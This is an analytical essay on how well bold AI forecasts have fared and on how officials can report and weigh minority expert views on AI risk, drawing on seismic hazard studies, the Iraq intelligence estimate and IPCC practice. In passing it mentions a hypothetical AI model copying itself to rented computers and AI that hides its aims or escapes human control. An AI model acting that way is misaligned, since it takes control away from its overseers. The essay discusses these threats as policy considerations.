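| 2026: AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate territories | Wrong |

This is an impressive record for a five-year forecast, but some of the entries could be marked differently. The Diplomacy system did well only when its opponents didn't know they were playing against a machine. Kokotajlo foresaw AI agents, but he thought developers would train language models on games, and instead they used programming, mathematics and web research. His section on 2024 also mentions "Harris' election", but Donald Trump won that election. None of the forecasts has a probability attached, so nobody can calculate a score.

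The people who have graded the story aren't neutral either. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo got everything right, then lists exceptions, but the blog's author had just helped him write AI 2027. Collier is more independent. She describes herself as a moderate by instinct and says the story's accuracy makes her nervous.

Kokotajlo told her that his record should make people trust his later forecasts more, but not without limit. He pointed out that AI 2027 covers more and larger changes than the 2021 story, which covered the steps from predicting text to chatbots, reasoning and agents.

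So far, AI 2027 has been roughly right about the direction of events but has overestimated their speed. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. By August 2026 the project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, which matches the figure Todd gives. But it had also removed some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so faster progress may not explain the whole increase. The project acknowledged that several other predictions were wrong. China had apparently not consolidated its AI companies' work, leading American companies were less secure than in the scenario, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had not risen.

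### The revision of November 2026

The same group then changed its forecast sharply. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather have only the AI than the best human researchers without it. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

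Their main reason was METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. If METR is right, even the best-known outliers were too cautious on this measure.

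The revision is a new forecast that no event has yet confirmed. Counting it as a success for AI 2027 would mean relying on the scenario's own authors to judge its accuracy. The evidence is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. At the bottom of that range, if AI still caused 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. The group's different methods gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

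Other people who take the danger seriously drew weaker conclusions from the same report. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complained that many people were only now making changes they should have made months before. Mother Jones reports that a sceptic of rapid self-improvement thought METR's report left out too much, and that METR's Ajeya Cotra called for far more concrete evidence.

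### Forgotten failures

People revisit bold forecasts that came true, so the successes are easy to find. Suppose 100 people each write a story about the next five years of AI. Five of them have insight and a 40% chance of writing a story that proves accurate, while the other 95 each have a 2% chance of doing so by luck. We should expect about four accurate stories, about two from each group.

A reader who finds one of the successful stories should raise the estimated chance that its author has real insight from 5% to 51%. But about 96 of the 100 stories failed, so the reader would be badly wrong to conclude from the successful ones that unusual stories about AI usually come true.

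When many forecasters try to beat one target, one can succeed by chance. LEAP asked its panellists about a test in which AI systems try to beat a fixed score set by superforecasters. One panellist, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), expected that with enough attempts, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

Some outlying forecasts have been wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and some others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected artificial general intelligence by now. He thinks critics make too much of this, because many more people dismissed the idea altogether. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, another well-known bullish forecast, claimed that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable lead. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks that claim as wrong, because Chinese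 models were only three to six months behind, but leaves open his forecast of artificial general intelligence by 2027.

Sceptics have also made wrong forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* records Jessica Taylor's 2023 guess that by 2025 AI might solve a particular word puzzle, but probably not some similar one that people find easy. She later marked the guess false and wrote that she had underestimated language models.

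Kokotajlo's failed warning about propaganda is more instructive, because it shows that a warning can fail even when many people share it. Collier recalls that in 2021 even people sceptical of AI's abilities worried that it would flood politics with misinformation. Kokotajlo now thinks he was probably wrong, although he adds that the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

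Publishing a fixed list of forecasts and grading all of them helps prevent failures from being forgotten. The annual State of AI Report has done this since 2018. Of its 69 graded forecasts, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. A success rate of 48% could be excellent or poor, depending on how surprising the forecasts were. To judge that, we would need to know what other people expected at the time.

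### Several successes with one cause

Even a complete record can make an outlier look more accurate than she is if most of the questions depend on the same thing. In the XPT, the experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, and the ratios for the other three AI results were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and together the results would favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of 65. But if language models improved faster than expected and this raised all four results, the evidence is closer to that of a single result, which would favour the experts by a factor of two to four.

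Todd's measures have the same problem. He explains that AI progress had sped up after 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. His own forecasts were often halfway between the faster and slower trends. Anyone who expected the faster trend to last would have done well on nearly every benchmark, and revenue also depends partly on what AI can do. Success across these measures would therefore reflect one good judgement, which could stop being right on all of them at once.

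### From capabilities to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute used XPT data to test whether people who forecast AI and other subjects well have a particular view of the long-term danger. It divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Good short-term forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. This gives readers no reason to favour either the concerned experts because AI advanced quickly or the superforecasters because of their records.

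Forecasters can differ in how accurately they predict AI's abilities and its effects. Kokotajlo's story was most accurate about what engineers would build next and least accurate about how it would affect politics. A forecast of catastrophe needs both kinds of accuracy, because the outcome also depends on how governments, companies and criminals respond to the technology. Todd and most other forecasters, by contrast, correctly expected little effect on growth or employment by now, even though AI's abilities exceeded most of their forecasts.

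Forecasts of capability are still relevant to risk, since LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe more likely if AI progresses rapidly. An expert whose low estimate of risk depended on slow progress should therefore raise it when progress is fast. One who already expected rapid progress and thought it manageable has much less reason to do so. The resolved questions have weakened one argument for a low estimate, but they can't show whether advanced AI will pursue harmful aims or whether people could stop it.

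### What would count as a fair test

A fair test would identify the outliers before anyone knows the answers. For example, an organiser could label every forecast in the highest and lowest tenths of a panel on the day a survey closes, and later compare all of them with that day's median. Using a later median would hide how unusual an outlier had been, because the aggregate moves too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the LEAP panel raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before the spring of 2026.

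Scoring the forecasts would also require numerical probabilities. In November 2026, according to Mother Jones, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. If no such disaster occurs, it will be hard to say how wrong he was. Even if he had said 10% and a sceptic had said 0.1%, six months without one would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 0.999/0.9, or 1.11.

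Claims about capability are easier to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a date for judging Anthropic's unusually early forecast. Redwood would consider the forecast false if, by the start of July 2027, AI is obviously unable to do any of the kinds of work the forecast implies, such as automating AI research.

The test would need many questions that don't all depend on the pace of AI progress, such as questions about laws, accidents, crime, public opinion and other technologies. It would also need a second set of questions. If 200 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about two of them will get at least nine right. Those two will look skilful, but they should average five on the next ten questions. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the LEAP forecasters who did best on questions like the programming test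 and study what else they believe. Their answers to later questions would show whether they had been skilful or lucky.

The XPT will provide a second set in 2030. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. But many of the AI questions may again depend on the pace of progress.

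Outlying forecasts can deserve more weight even if they are usually wrong. Suppose that on each of 100 independent questions, 19 experts say 1% and one says 99%, and the event happens on ten of them. The dissenters are wrong on the other 90, but the median forecast of 1% and the mean of 5.9% are both below the actual frequency of 10%, so both give the dissenters too little weight. If only two of the events had happened, the mean would have given them too much.

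## How can a minority view reach the people who decide?

Suppose a safety measure costs 3 and would fully avert a loss of 100, so it is worth buying if the probability of the loss exceeds 3%. An official has to decide from a one-line summary of the ten experts' forecasts, eight of which are 1% and two 50%. The measure looks worth buying if the analyst reports their mean, 10.8%, but not if he reports their median, 1%, or the geometric mean of their odds, 2.5%.

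The forecasts are the same in each case, so the analyst has in effect made the decision by choosing a formula. For many measures the formula would make no difference. If this one cost 0.5, it would be worth adopting under all three figures, and if it cost 20, under none. The official most needs to hear about the dissent when the threshold falls between the figures.

She can also ask how likely the dissenters are to be right about AI, which is a better question than which formula to use. If their view implies a 50% risk and the majority's implies 1%, the measure is worthwhile whenever the dissenters have more than about a 4% chance of being right, since 0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 1% is almost exactly 3%. She doesn't have to settle the dispute, but she needs the dissenters' arguments to judge whether their view deserves that much credence.

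Even a view that she thinks is almost certainly wrong can be worth investigating. Suppose she gives the dissenters a 2% chance of being right. Her estimate of the risk is then 1.98%, so she doesn't buy the measure and her expected loss is 1.98. If she could learn from a study beforehand which side was right, she would buy the measure only if the dissenters were right, and her expected cost would be 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 1, or 1.04. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.94 for the study, almost a third of the price of the measure. A real study would be less conclusive, so it would be worth less.

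If the measure in this example averted only half the loss, the probability of the loss would have to be above 6% to justify the cost. The people who pay for the measure may not be the people it protects. The calculation also doesn't establish how much credence the dissenters deserve.

### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

Seismologists had a similar problem in the 1980s, when two teams estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States and got very different means. One of the five ground-motion experts on the panel at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models. This raised the mean so much that the laboratory also published results without that expert's input.

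American regulators and the power industry then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its procedure in 1997. A SSHAC study is now meant to represent the centre, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations of the data. The centre is the best-supported interpretation, the body covers most of the others around it, and the range extends to outlying ones that a specialist could still defend.

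The procedure assigns arguing and judging to different people. Proponents present their own models at workshops and criticise one another's. Evaluators, who must put their own preferences aside, test the models against the data and give each a weight in a logic tree, a diagram that branches wherever defensible models differ. A review panel checks that the evaluators haven't overlooked any view or dismissed one without good reason.

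Suppose one model, with a weight of 90%, puts the annual chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 10,000, and another, with a weight of 10%, puts it at 1 in 500. The weighted mean is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00029, or about 1 in 3,400. The minority model contributes more than two thirds of that figure. Anyone who reads the tree can see this and ask why the minority model has a weight of 10% and not 1%.

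Swiss plant operators commissioned PEGASOS, a SSHAC study of the most elaborate kind. Its 2004 results put the hazard well above earlier estimates, with a wide range of uncertainty. The operators then paid for a second study, with new ground measurements at the plants, to narrow that range.

SSHAC would be harder to apply to AI. Seismologists can extrapolate from thousands of small earthquakes, and they broadly agree on what makes a model defensible. AI experts disagree about whether a long theoretical argument counts as evidence, so the evaluators would have to take a side before they could assign weights. The larger studies also take years, and AI may change a great deal in that time.

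### The dissents on Iraq

When American intelligence agencies write a joint estimate, an agency that disagrees can add an objection under its own name. In the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They cited its attempts to buy aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium.

The State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge specialists, accepted that Iraq was rebuilding it but thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had not revived the programme and that the tubes were for rockets.

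The written dissents were correct, but they did little to change the debate. In the version it published that month, the CIA noted only that some specialists disagreed with the majority about the tubes. It didn't mention that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts, and it left out the State Department's broader objection. In July 2003 the White House acknowledged that neither the president nor his national security adviser had read the whole classified estimate.

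No agency objected to the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong. A system for recording dissent cannot help when every agency makes the same error. A correct dissent also does not show that dissenting agencies are usually right.

### What the IPCC left out about ice sheets

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, projected in 2007 that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because the IPCC thought scientists understood it too poorly to give a likelihood or an upper bound. The IPCC explained the omission in its report, but people quoted the numbers without the explanation. The IPCC's 2001 range had gone up to 88 cm, so a reader comparing the two could easily think the danger had shrunk.

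Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised this in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* that year. They accepted that consensus had helped persuade governments that humans were warming the planet, but argued that policymakers now also needed to know about the extreme possibilities on which scientists did not agree. They said the IPCC should draw on expert elicitation and report disagreements instead of leaving them out.

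By 2021 the IPCC had changed its approach. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100. It also added a low-likelihood, high-impact storyline in which the rise approaches 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150. The storyline describes how this could happen, for example through the early break-up of the floating ice shelves that hold back Antarctic glaciers. The IPCC drew partly on the ice-sheet elicitations of Bamber and colleagues, and marked the result as low confidence.

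This is a clear improvement, because a city planning a flood barrier now has the number that the 2007 range left out. But the IPCC says only that it cannot rule the storyline out, and an engineer choosing between a barrier for 1 m and one for 2 m still needs some idea of how likely the storyline is.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. They write that some experts consider it implausible that AI will escape human control, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because of its severity. They attribute the disagreement to differing views on what AI will be able to do, whether it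 will tend to use its abilities to undermine human control, and where people will deploy it.

These questions help an official see what the experts disagree about. But the passage gives no head counts or probabilities, and would read the same whether 5% or 60% of experts were worried. The contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of AI takeover, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject the use of such probabilities in policy. A reader cannot tell how far either camp would accept the passage's wording.

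The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had a "Differing views" section. The UK government, which commissioned the report, promoted it as highlighting areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". The 2026 edition has no such section. Setting out both sides in the main text makes a disagreement harder to overlook than a note at the back would, but without a separate section, contributors have nowhere to object in their own words.

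The 2026 edition uses four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each comes with an explanation of how it could happen and a historical parallel. Progress might level off as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, or accelerate as DNA sequencing did from 2000 to 2020. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and give no probabilities. Officials therefore see even a scenario that few experts expect, but those who can fund only one plan get no help in choosing between the four.

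### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) recommend leaving out the probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

Forecasters cannot estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting similar past events, because there are none. The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, but only for today's technology. Forecasters also lack a reliable theory to calculate from. Astronomers have one for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how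 technology and governments will develop. AI forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They argue that a good track record can't make up for a missing explanation here. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that if the two answer different sets of ordinary questions, reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

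These figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the small difference between the forecasters. If they answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's practical point still holds, because nobody has a record of 1,000 resolved and independent questions about events at all like an AI catastrophe.

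Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, independently of the statistics, that a liberal government should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that bans the free release of powerful AI models owes an explanation to the people who wanted to use them, and "the experts' average was 10%" is not an adequate one. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

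One reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor why, if nobody knows the risk, a policy shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. This is a good question, because an official who rejects the measure costing 3 is acting as if the risk were below 3%, whether or not she writes a number down. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that whoever wants to restrict others bears the burden of proof. That is convincing for a ban, but much less so for a measure that restricts nobody, such as training investigators or keeping backups.

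Another reader pointed out that a probability of doom usually includes a guess about what governments will do, whereas decision-makers need to know the risk if governments do nothing further. If the eight experts in the majority say 1% because they expect measures like this one, they might say 5% if it were not adopted. The median would then be 5%, and even the most conservative summary of the panel would justify the measure. Organisers can avoid this problem by asking for two probabilities, one with the measure and one without.

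In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus replied to the essay and defended probabilities as a complement to scenarios and a way to hold forecasters to account. That works for forecasts that will resolve soon, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept.

### A partly sympathetic answer

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but has more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her fears. She compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumours, even those that are some evidence, because rules that everyone can accept protect people from biased judges. Scientific standards likewise exclude some good arguments, so scientists reach the truth late. She expects that if governments relaxed these standards, the result would more probably be vaccine bans than sensible regulation of AI.

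But she thinks the same caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. METR found in a randomised trial that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down. When it tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. Cotra still hopes researchers can build a consensus strong enough to support technical standards in time, partly because there is now so much AI behaviour to study.

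Her example of a correct outlier is the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, about eighty years before a scientific consensus formed. Arrhenius was right about the mechanism, but he expected the warming to take many centuries and to be mostly welcome, so a government that trusted him completely would have seen no reason to burn less coal. An outlier can be right about how something works and wrong about what to do, so officials need to know which part of a dissenting view their decision depends on.

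### Planning without agreed probabilities

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as figures to optimise around. They say that language models drafted most of their study, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Models' answers about AI risk vary much less than researchers' answers do, so it is especially important for a person to check a text drafted this way for missing minority views.

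Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful whenever powerful AI arrives, such as government staff who can test AI systems, from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline. Officials can start on the first kind without settling the dispute over timelines. For the second, they recommend agreeing in advance on what would prompt a reassessment. Their examples include AI that can complete weeks-long software projects on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research.

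They also warn against letting such indicators trigger a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to challenge it for years, but no single milestone has changed policy much. Once a milestone is reached, people dispute what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. It is more realistic to require officials to meet and reassess the situation at that point than to require them to act.

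Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed method in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis, however likely the crisis is. For example, if a model copied itself to rented computers tonight, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and would that agency have the legal power to shut the computers down?

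The method has three steps:

1. **Build a library of scenarios.** The planners choose three yes-or-no conditions for each type of threat, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They aim for variety, not likelihood.
2. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters judge whether it would apply, whether a government could use it without preparation, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help and what harm it might do.
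3. **Apply a decision rule.** A government might want capabilities that help in most scenarios without backfiring, or only those that would be indispensable in the worst ones.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Two of them, getting the responsible institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most rules. If that held in a full study, officials who disagree about the risk could still agree on where to start.

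The exception matters for tail scenarios. When the team counted only capabilities that would decisively change the outcome, getting institutions to act qualified in about one of the library's 28 scenarios (4%), and containing an AI system already in use qualified in about nine (32%). The measures that people with different views can agree on may therefore not be the ones that would stop a catastrophe.

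The method also doesn't settle the argument about probabilities, but moves it to the choice of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that if every scenario counts equally, the mix of scenarios in the library implicitly sets the weights, and that their own library fits a world of very fast AI progress better than one of slow progress. They also don't say when a government should invest in each capability. The pilot shows how the method works but provides little evidence about what governments need, because the team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 capabilities, each rated at most twice.

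Existing screening rules can exclude a minority view before anyone debates it. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, which averages about 1 in 64,000 a year, above the likelihood threshold. But they expected the danger to come late, so the two-year limit would still exclude it.

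### Paralysis and capture

Officials who must respond to every tail scenario may never finish. The full version of the capability study would need 65 × 28 = 1,820 sets of ratings from each rater to cover only four types of threat. Sarma and colleagues add that if officials prepare because catastrophes cost far more than precautions, the same reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the extreme version of this argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty is worth avoiding however improbable it is. The harm from excessive caution is harder to see, since nobody can count the inventions that a premature rule prevented.

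Attention to tails also rewards people who exaggerate. Suppose nine experts say 1% and the tenth wants the government to buy the measure costing 3. If officials use the mean, he only has to say 22% to push the mean above the threshold. If they use the geometric mean of the odds, he would have to say 99.9%, but an opponent of regulation can then lower the result by exaggerating in the other direction. When all ten experts say 5%, one of them can bring the combined forecast down to 1.7% by switching to one in a million.

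Capture can happen without anyone being dishonest. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios used to draw up an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which left other dangers with less influence on the list. The planners were working in the years after September 11 and probably just wrote down the threats that were on their minds.

A sensible defence is to record any panel member's unusual scenario, but to fund a measure only if its supporters explain the mechanism, name something observable that would count against their view, and show what else the measure is good for. Sceptics who want to block a measure should also have to meet the first two conditions, especially if they work for a company it would restrict.

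### Four ways to report a split panel

An analyst could report the ten forecasts to the official in any of these ways:

| Format | What she learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Eight experts say 1% and two say 50% | No reasons, so she may simply average them |
| Clusters with reasons | The two think training produces AI that hides its aims, and the eight disagree | The analyst chooses and describes the clusters |
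| Named dissent | Who the two are, and their case in their own words | Some experts can't speak openly |
| Triggers for reassessment | Which findings should reopen the decision | The evidence may come too late |

The full distribution of forecasts takes the least work to produce and is the hardest format to distort. It matters most when the average doesn't resemble any individual answer. But it only shows how many forecasters hold a minority view, not how good their arguments are.

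Sorting experts into clusters can show the reasons behind their views, though the labels can be unfair. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who had never heard of certain ideas from AI safety research worried less and were more likely to see AI as a controllable tool. The survey's author suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but it may also be that people who already worry are the ones who read it. An official who saw the clusters labelled "informed" and "uninformed" would discount the sceptics before hearing their case. Comparing clusters can also hide common ground. In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

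When dissenters are named, the official can call them and ask questions. The official can also see whether the objection comes from the people who know most about the point in dispute, which the public version of the Iraq estimate left out. Naming works better for senior professors than for engineers bound by confidentiality agreements. A trusted intermediary could check an engineer's identity and publish only her field and argument.

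Triggers are particularly useful for AI because written assessments go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI could complete software tasks 20 to 30 minutes long 80% of the time. By April that length had reached three hours. An official with a trigger set at two hours would have reviewed the issue that spring instead of relying on the old figure until the next yearly edition.

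The formats can fit together on half a page. The analyst could give all ten forecasts and a paragraph from each side in its own words, and note that the measure would be worthwhile if the dissenters had at least a 4% chance of being right. The page could then name an audit for hidden aims that both sides agree would be informative, and say when its results are due. The warning about the dissent should be next to the headline number, in case an official reads only that line.
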